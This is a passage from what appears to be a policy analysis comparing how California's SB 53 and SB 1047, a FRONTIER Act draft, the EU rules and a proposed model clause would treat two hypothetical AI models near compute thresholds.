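California's SB 53 places no duties on the startup if it has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047's agency could not have extended the law to the model, because the model cost far less than $100 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have let the Under Secretary lower the threshold. In the EU, the scientific panel could send an alert and the Commission could designate the model.

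Under the model clause, the startup would have registered the model before release. With luck, the Agency would have chosen it for testing and found the problem while only one copy existed. Otherwise, the Agency could cover the model as soon as it had the laboratory's results, and would then receive reports on it. The Agency could not recall copies people had already downloaded, and it would need a separate emergency power to stop further downloads.

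The staff would then have to reconsider the yearly number. If the startup used ordinary data and a better training method, others can do the same, and danger already begins at or below 3 × 10^24 operations. The staff could not then justify recommending 10^25 again. If the ability came from specialised biological data, it would be better to set a lower threshold only for models trained on such data, like the 10^23 threshold in President Biden's order. Lowering the general threshold would bring in many harmless models to catch one unusual kind.

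In the second case, a company spends about $210 million to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model answers schoolchildren's questions in 200 languages. The company removed advanced biology, chemistry and hacking material from the training data, and the model shows none of the listed abilities in thorough tests.

In California, the company must publish a report and give notice of incidents whatever the tests show. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could exempt the model only by raising the threshold to at least 3 × 10^26, which would also exempt every dangerous model between the old threshold and the new one. The EU would let the company argue that the missing training data make its model an exception.

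The clause would cover the model from the start, and the company would have to file reports and pay for independent tests. If the tests cost $1 million, they would add about half a percent to the cost of training. The Agency could then exempt the model from the clause for a year, but it should repeat some of the tests itself first. The exemption has to expire because capability test results go out of date.

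One harmless model would hardly affect the yearly number, since another company using the same compute may get a very different result by training on unfiltered data. If the Agency released most of the models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and its tests of smaller registered models also found nothing, the staff would have good reason to recommend a higher number the following February.
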